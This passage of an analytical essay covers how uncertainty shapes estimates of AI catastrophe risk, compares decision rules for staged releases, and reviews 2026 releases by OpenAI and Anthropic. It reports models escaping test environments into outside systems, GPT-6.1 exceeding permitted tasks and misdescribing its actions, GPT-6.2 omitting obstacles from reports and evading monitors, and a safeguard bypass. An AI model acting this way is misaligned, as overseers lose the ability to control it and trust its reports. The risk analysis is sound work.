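The real unknowns may be correlated too. For example, Bates says that building AI by copying human brains might change both when advanced AI arrives and how easy it is to align with human values. He calls the method "incredibly brittle" to such correlations and did not manage to correct for them.

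### When the spread matters

A developer who is making a single decision, has no chance to learn more, and cares only about whether a catastrophe happens needs to know only the mean probability of catastrophe. Suppose full release is equally likely to add 0 or 9 percentage points to that probability. It is then as risky as a release that certainly adds 4.5 points. If the benefit is worth 3 points of added risk, the developer should hold back in both cases.

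The spread matters if the developer can learn more before deciding. Research can't change the decision when the added danger is known to be 4.5 points, but when it is equally likely to be 0 or 9, research that settles the question allows full release half the time, for an average gain of 1.5 points.

This supports Bates's advice to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. That advice doesn't depend on the 1.6 percent figure. In his simulation, one of the most informative questions was whether AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity. The self-described experts gave this an average probability of 76 percent, compared with 57 percent for all respondents, and this question accounted for most of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates.

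The spread also matters when the same unknown hazard applies repeatedly. Over ten years, a hazard known to be 0.01 a month is far more dangerous than an uncertain one that averages 0.01, as in the earlier example. A regulator who has to be 95 percent confident that the hazard is below some limit also needs to know the spread.

Bates took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humanity has seen no sign of aliens. The question there is how likely it is that no alien civilisations exist, which the spread of possible numbers shows but their average doesn't. Bates repeats an example by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50 percent chance that we are alone. For AI, the question is how likely a catastrophe is, and the average of the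 possible probabilities does give that likelihood.

### A narrow interval from one structure

Adding probability distributions to a model can also make its result look far more certain than it is. A 2026 analysis estimates the probability that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysis includes six threats, such as AI that improves itself or deceives its developers, and two or three barriers against each. It multiplies the probability of each threat by the probability that all its barriers fail, then adds the six results. Across 1,000 draws, the median is 12.8 percent, and 90 percent of the draws fall between 11.3 and 14.4 percent.

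The interval is much narrower than the range of opinion in surveys of experts. It is narrow because the analysis samples every input independently, so an estimate that is too high for one threat tends to be offset by one that is too low for another. Independent sampling is reasonable only if the errors are unrelated, but the same alignment techniques are a barrier against three of the six threats. If those techniques work worse than expected, they probably do so against all three.

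If all the errors move together, so that every input is high or low in the same draws, the same input ranges give a 90 percent interval of about 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That is more than five times as wide, and running more draws would not reveal the problem.

The central estimate also assumes that the barriers fail independently. Three barriers that each fail half the time will all fail at once 12.5 percent of the time if they are independent, but 50 percent of the time if one weakness defeats them all. With the study's most likely inputs, the total probability is 12.4 percent if the barriers are independent and about 38 percent if the barriers against each threat fail together as often as those inputs allow.

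Neither extreme is likely to be right, but an AI able to deceive its overseers could plausibly defeat several barriers at once. If the other inputs are correct, 12.8 percent therefore looks more like a low estimate than a central one. The result's agreement with expert surveys doesn't settle this, because many of the inputs were inferred from experts' estimates.

### Weighting several models

An analyst can account for uncertainty about the model's structure by giving each candidate model a weight. In every draw, the computer picks a model according to the weights, samples its inputs and uses that model until the end of the plan. With equal weights on the state and step models, the average probability of catastrophe in the three-stage example is 6.4 percent.

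The simulation should not average the two hazards within a draw, because that would create a third model that nobody proposed. With fast growth, averaging the hazards gives a catastrophe probability of 15.7 percent, while averaging the two models' probabilities gives 15.2 percent. The difference is small here but can be large when the hazards are large.

With equal weights, full release adds 3.1 points of danger for a benefit worth 3 points, so staying at 40 percent use is better by 0.1 points. If the analyst gives the state model a weight below about 45 percent, full release becomes the better plan. Two analysts with weights of 40 and 50 percent would therefore recommend different plans, and we can't tell from the evidence which of them is right.

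Equal weights are not neutral, because they depend on how the analyst counts models. Suppose an analyst includes five slight variations of the state model and one step model. Giving all six the same weight puts five sixths of the total on the state model's assumption and raises the average probability of catastrophe to about 7.8 percent, even though the extra variations add no evidence for that assumption. For the same reason, a forecast that pools many published models can mostly reflect whichever approach researchers found easiest to copy.

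A weighted mixture at least shows whether uncertainty about the model affects the decision. If the developer could learn for certain which of the two models was right before committing to a plan, the average gain would be 0.6 points. A gate that opens the last stage unless the first two years show fast growth gains more, 1.0 points with equal weights. With the gate in place, knowing the right model would add only 0.05 points. The models disagree most about fast growth, and the gate prevents full release when early growth is fast.

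### When the argument itself may be wrong

A mixture covers only models that somebody has written down. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider the possibility that the whole argument behind a risk estimate is mistaken. Their main example is the claim that a particle collider has a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. They write the probability of disaster as

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

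Suppose a calculation puts the probability of disaster at one in a million. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is flawed, and a 1 percent chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds one in 100,000 to the probability of disaster. The total is then about eleven times the calculated figure. Making the calculation more precise can't bring the total below one in 100,000, because the chance of a flaw remains, but checking for mistakes can reduce that chance.

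A flaw could be an arithmetic error, a false theory or a model that leaves something out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg give the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers expected at most 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so even flawless calculations would have given the wrong answer.

This correction matters most when the calculated probability is very small. The same doubts would change almost nothing about the 4.5 percent in the three-stage example. But Li and colleagues' formula gave a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ for an intelligence explosion within 12 months, if each improvement raises capability by 1 percent. With a figure that small, practically all of the real probability comes from the chance that the formula doesn't apply.

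The method's weak point is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, so the analyst has to estimate how dangerous the system would seem without the argument. That is often the question the argument was supposed to settle. A separate argument for safety can help only if the same mistake would not undermine both.

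### Choosing without weights

If no weights seem defensible, a developer can use the minimax-regret rule. A plan's regret in each case is its shortfall from the best plan for that case, and the rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. It uses no probabilities for the models, although in this example each model's results are still averages over the growth rates.

The table gives the results in points gained or lost compared with staying at 40 percent.

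| Plan for year 3 | State model | Step model | Average with equal weights | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | −1.5 | +1.2 | −0.1 | 2.4 |
| Stay at 40 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Open fully unless growth was fast | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.0 | 0.1 |

The gate has by far the smallest regret. It is the best plan in the state model and nearly the best in the step model, so the developer doesn't have to decide which model to believe.

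If a gate isn't possible, minimising the largest regret favours a compromise. Suppose the benefit rises in proportion to the extra use. Committing to about 66 percent use in the third year then has a largest regret of 0.7 points, compared with 1.2 for staying at 40 percent and 1.5 for full release. With equal weights on the models, the compromise does slightly worse on average than staying at 40 percent, but it protects the developer against a large mistake, whichever model that mistake comes from.

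Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies this rule to an AI company's compute. A regulator wants more safety research and can take the compute for it from customers or from capability research. The regulator has to set the shares before it knows how safety research works. In the main case, customers can lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

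The exercise covers 13 possible technologies of safety research. They differ in how productive the research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from growing compute, and whether it accidentally speeds up capability research, which Gan calls spillover. In some, danger continues after the takeoff period. A computer search tries every combination of shares in steps of half a percentage point, keeps those that meet both limits under all 13 technologies, and picks the one with the smallest maximum regret.

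If customers can use all the compute that capability research frees when it finishes, the chosen rule gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety research and 35.5 percent to customers. At full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The table shows the probability of catastrophe in seven of the 13 technologies. Regret is measured in percentage points against the best constant shares for a regulator who knew the technology.

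| How safety research works | Full speed | Fixed rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| 1.5 times as productive | 51.11% | 30.71% | 0.00 |
| Half as productive | 93.54% | 88.38% | 0.00 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
| Benefits from growing compute | 59.22% | 35.23% | 0.00 |
| Benefits from growing compute, with spillover | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |
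| Central case, with all danger continuing after takeoff | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |

The regret is zero in all ten technologies without spillover. In those cases, how well safety research works does not affect when capability arrives or what customers lose, so the regulator can choose from the same rules in each. More safety research is also better in each, so an informed regulator would also choose a share of 14.5 percent, the largest, in half-point steps, that the limit on lost services allows without slowing capability research.

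Zero regret therefore means that better information would not have changed the choice, not that the rule is safe. If all the danger continues after the takeoff period, the rule leaves a 99.25 percent probability of catastrophe but still has zero regret, because no other feasible rule in the search does better.

With spillover, safety research also advances capability, so customers get better models sooner and lose less. A regulator who knew this could require more safety research. The fixed rule can't, because it must also keep customers' losses acceptable if there is no spillover. Learning in advance whether spillover exists would reduce the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it unchanged. The regulator should therefore study spillover first, even though the productivity of safety research has a much larger effect on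 the danger.

Gan notes that regret measured in percentage points is compressed when catastrophe is nearly certain. For a technology with low productivity, poor transfer to stronger models and spillover, the regret is only 0.24 points, but the informed choice would raise the chance of survival by about an eighth, from 1.94 percent under the fixed rule to 2.18 percent. The rules could rank differently if regret were measured in cumulative hazard.

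The 13 technologies also don't cover uncertainty about whether customers can use the compute that capability research frees, which changes the best fixed rule. If customers can't use it, they lose less when that research slows. The best fixed rule then cuts capability research to 41 percent and gives 14 percent to safety research, with a largest regret of 4.86 points, compared with at least 8.92 if capability research stays at 50 percent. Gan chooses a separate rule for each condition, so a regulator who doesn't know which condition holds still has to choose a rule.

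The 13 technologies also don't include different rates of capability growth, apart from the effect of spillover. Gan repeated the exercise with 12 changes to other inputs, including a nine-month takeoff. The largest regret without spillover was 1.13 points, in the nine-month case. This suggests the finding isn't limited to an 18-month takeoff, but the exercise doesn't test one rule against several growth rates at once.

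### A speed limit for the worst case

Another way to avoid weights is to choose the policy with the best worst-case result. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, uses this approach for a regulator facing a company that may know more than the regulator does. The technology is either beneficial or harmful. The regulator has a probability for each, but doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly how the company values the results. The regulator does know that the company is at least as keen on the technology as society is, because the company gains more from success or suffers less from failure.

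The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it were in control, given what is known by then. The company may not go beyond that level, but it may expand more slowly.

The argument that no policy has a better worst case starts from the possibility that the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't. If so, no tax or rule can do better than direct control of the technology by the regulator, so the value of direct control is the most any policy can guarantee.

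It remains to show that the speed limit never does worse than this. If the company expands as fast as the limit allows, it follows the path the regulator would have chosen. If it expands more slowly, it must have a reason, such as private evidence of danger or an expectation of learning more soon. Because the company is more eager to expand than society is, any reason strong enough to hold it back is also strong enough to justify the delay for society. The full proof must cover many dates and information that comes both from use and from the passage of time.

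Suppose, with invented numbers, that wide deployment is worth +3 to society if the technology is beneficial and −2 if it is harmful, with equal probabilities. The regulator would allow it because the average is +0.5. If the company learns nothing more, it deploys, and society gets that average. If the company can learn whether the technology is harmful, it holds back when it is, because it would suffer some of the harm, and society's average rises to +1.5. A tax could do worse than either outcome. If the company has the same information and values as society, a tax of 0.6 stops a deployment worth 0.5 on average, leaving society with 0.

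Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy that both offers the best guarantee and always gives the regulator reason to keep it. Under other policies, the regulator may later want to change the terms, and a company that expects this can speed up or stall to get better terms. The result still holds if a harmful technology can become beneficial over time, for example through safety research, but the limit must account for this.

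The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company but not about the danger. To calculate the speed limit, the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is harmful, an estimate of the harm at each level of use and a model of what the regulator itself will learn. If it can't choose between the state and step models, it also has to give them weights. The model has only one company, and the argument could fail with several competitors because one might expand quickly out of fear of its rivals.

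### Cases nobody listed

Methods that avoid weights still depend heavily on which cases the analyst includes. Suppose the developer adds to the three-stage example a third model in which full release causes no extra danger. Staying at 40 percent has a regret of 3 points in that model. If no gate is available and the developer has to choose between the two original plans, the minimax-regret rule switches from staying at 40 percent to full release, whose largest regret is still 1.5. This happens however unlikely the developer thinks the harmless model is, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

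Excluding a model as too implausible is therefore a judgement about probability, even if nobody writes down a number. Gan's results depend on the list in the same way. Without the three technologies that have spillover, the largest regret in the main case would be zero instead of 5.90 points. The gate in the three-stage example is less sensitive to the list. Including the harmless model raises the gate's largest regret from 0.1 to about 0.75 points, which is still the smallest of the three plans.

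In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can list every harm the most advanced AI could cause. They contrast this with medicine, where a regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs. With AI, some possible harms have never happened, and nobody has thought of them. In their view, probabilities lose much of their meaning when we can't describe the events they refer to.

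They propose a regular exercise to make the list longer. One group writes detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, and insurance specialists estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups work independently, so that the people who invent a scenario don't also decide how likely it is. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In 2024, it had them estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

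This can help people think of harms they hadn't imagined. Carpenter and colleagues think it can also reduce exaggerated fears, because people have to spell out how a disaster would happen. They accept that it can't remove the underlying uncertainty.

Their claim about probabilities is too strong if it means that an analyst can say nothing about unlisted harms. An analyst can give a probability to "something not on this list", just as an engineer can allow for unknown faults. But it is hard to find evidence for that probability and to know how it differs between plans, and only the difference affects the choice.

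In the three-stage example, suppose unlisted harms add the same amount of risk to full release, compared with staying at 40 percent, at every growth rate. With equal weights on the state and step models, the gate remains better than never opening the last stage as long as this added risk is below about 1.4 percentage points. A test of capability growth can't show whether the added risk is below that threshold.

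## What actual staged releases show about fixed plans

In the three-stage example, the developer keeps to its plan whatever happens, and all the danger comes from systems it has released. The AI releases of 2026 test both assumptions. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version that OpenAI decided not to release, and from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which went offline three days after its launch.

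### GPT-6 Astra

More than a year earlier, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had tied safeguards to two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

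On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, after a few days of tests, so no schedule written in the spring could have included it. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

By 18 August, the slowdown had spread beyond Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. One reason was the doubt about Astra, and another was a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into an outside company's systems during a test. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

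In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "over the coming days". Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity features, which OpenAI planned to open later to more people who defend computer systems.

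The first two stages were only days apart, which left little time to learn from the first before starting the second. The limit on cybersecurity features was more like the stages in the example. Because of it, OpenAI released some of the model's abilities more slowly than others, so an analyst can't represent the release with a single number for how much the model is used.

### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

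On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI had meant to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

During that pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The September incident involved a different model, used for research. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks and described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

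Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It was also better at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of the model's inaccurate reporting. GPT-6.2 may have reported much more accurately than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether it held both models to the same standard.

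### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available to a small number of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

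The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests. Anthropic complied with the order, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

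A simulation of the original launch would have included 22 days of public use by 1 July, but there were actually about three. If danger were proportional to use, the simulation would have overestimated the danger from customers in those weeks about sevenfold.

### Changes that followed a gate

The table compares the main changes of plan with the rules the companies had published beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Did it follow a gate stated in advance? |
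|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 | No, it followed a government order |
| By 18 August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Mostly not, although the doubt about Astra contributed |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new controls | Largely, although OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical |
| 1–3 September | OpenAI releases Astra but restricts its cybersecurity features | Partly, because the gate required adequate safeguards but OpenAI chose which ones |
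| 20 September | OpenAI stops training its most advanced models | No, it followed an incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear, because Jain referred to a bar but did not say where it was |

An analyst who had simulated OpenAI's rule as written would have predicted stronger safeguards for Astra but not the September pause. An analyst who had run the same kind of simulation for Anthropic would not have predicted the government's order. To include such events, an analyst could add a chance of interruption to each month of the plan. That chance should probably rise with capability, since stronger models gave OpenAI and the government more reason to step in.

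### The companies' rules also changed

The gates themselves changed. In August, OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs could continue.

Anthropic had made a larger change in February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, external review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by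 8 July. Some revisions added oversight. In April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, gained the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers.

OpenAI's framework kept a requirement that can stop development, and OpenAI used it in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity concerns. But the requirement leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, because an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that a standard of "sufficiently" minimising risk is nearly meaningless because it would fit any level of danger.

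Competition can weaken both companies' rules. OpenAI has said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released high-risk AI (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). A developer is probably most tempted to loosen a gate when its rivals are advancing quickly, which is also when the gate is likely to matter most. A simulation that always enforces the gate will therefore tend to overstate its effect. The analyst could treat the chance that the developer waives the gate as another unknown, correlated with the growth rate.

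### Danger before release

In the July and September incidents, OpenAI's models reached outside systems during testing or training, with no customer involved. These incidents contradict the hazard formula in the three-stage example, under which a system poses no danger if nobody outside the company can use it. OpenAI now treats unauthorised actions by a model as a danger in both development and deployment.

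An analyst can add the missing exposure with a second term:

monthly hazard = 0.0001 × (public use × released capability + internal use × internal capability)

Suppose internal use is as dangerous as 10 percent of full release would be at the same capability, and the company's internal models are always four months ahead of its public ones. Both numbers are invented. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe over three years, with the same growth rates as before.

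| Plan | Public use only | With internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Release nothing | 0% | 1.9% |
| Stay at 40 percent in year 3 | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Full release in year 3 | 8.4% | 9.9% |

Internal use hardly affects the choice between the last two plans, since full release still adds 4.3 points of danger, down from 4.5 without internal use. But releasing nothing is no longer safe, and three quarters of its danger comes from the fastest growth rate. At that rate, a four-month lead makes the internal models twice as capable as the public ones. The developer can reduce this danger by pausing training or improving containment, but not by changing the release schedule.

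The internal hazard also depends on how quickly people notice a problem. OpenAI tested its improved monitoring on a simulation of the July incident and, the Tribune reports, claimed that it could have alerted staff more than 30 hours before the models broke into the outside company. In September, the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

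OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and again before public release. OpenAI also now aims to train its most advanced models without live internet access. A simulation of this plan would need three levels of exposure, starting long before customers get access.

Even after release, the number of users is a poor measure of danger. A company can offer the same underlying model widely with strong safeguards and narrowly with weaker ones, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Safeguards can also change a lot from one model to the next. When OpenAI tested requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent, so Astra let through about a fifth as many. If misuse depended only on how many such requests succeed, Astra could have almost five times as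 many malicious users as GPT-5.6 Sol without causing more misuse. But each success might do more harm, because Astra is more capable.

### What outsiders can't see

This record covers a few releases by two companies in one year, and most of the details come from the companies themselves. Independent test results don't always match theirs. OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to reach forbidden targets in a test based on the July incident, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of attempts. But Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute, in its own simulations, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. Both results could be right, since the tests were different, but whether a model passes a gate might depend on which test the company uses.

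People outside OpenAI also can't say how long the August pauses delayed Astra. Axios noted at the time that Astra's release date was unclear, although a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration it planned a delay. Even if the planned date were known, nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept to it, so the absence of a catastrophe after the pauses doesn't show that they prevented one.

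The record may also be one-sided. A company gets credit for announcing that it delayed a model for safety reasons, but has little reason to announce that it released one earlier than planned. The visible changes are therefore mostly delays and restrictions, and an analyst who assumed that developers depart from their plans only to be more cautious would probably underestimate the danger.

Outside experts have also underestimated how fast capabilities grow. The UK institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The tested model did not have the public version's safeguards.

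### The case for fixed paths

Simulating a fixed schedule gives a useful baseline even if developers don't keep to it. Suppose everyone expects that when growth is fast, the developer in the three-stage example will break its promise of full release half the time and stay at 40 percent. Using the original formula, the average probability of catastrophe is then 6.8 percent, compared with 8.4 percent if the developer keeps to the schedule. The comparison shows a regulator that 1.6 points of safety depend on the developer stopping at 40 percent, which nobody has promised it will do. Even with that chance of stopping included, the schedule is 2.9 points more dangerous than committing to 40 percent. If full release is worth 3 points, as before, the schedule's extra benefits average only about 2.6 points, so the regulator shouldn't approve it just because the developer might stop in time.

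A fixed path can also serve as a commitment, because it is much easier to see when a company breaks a specific promise than when it breaks a promise to act responsibly. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argues that Anthropic's earlier policy stated clearly when the company would pause, and that making this unconditional promise conditional was therefore a massive change.

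The same case shows the limits of voluntary commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes outsiders who thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some who concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Any harm this did to Anthropic was not enough to prevent the change. A licence or a law would make a commitment harder to abandon, and Anthropic has called for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Such rules would also reduce the pressure from competitors that don't make the same promise.
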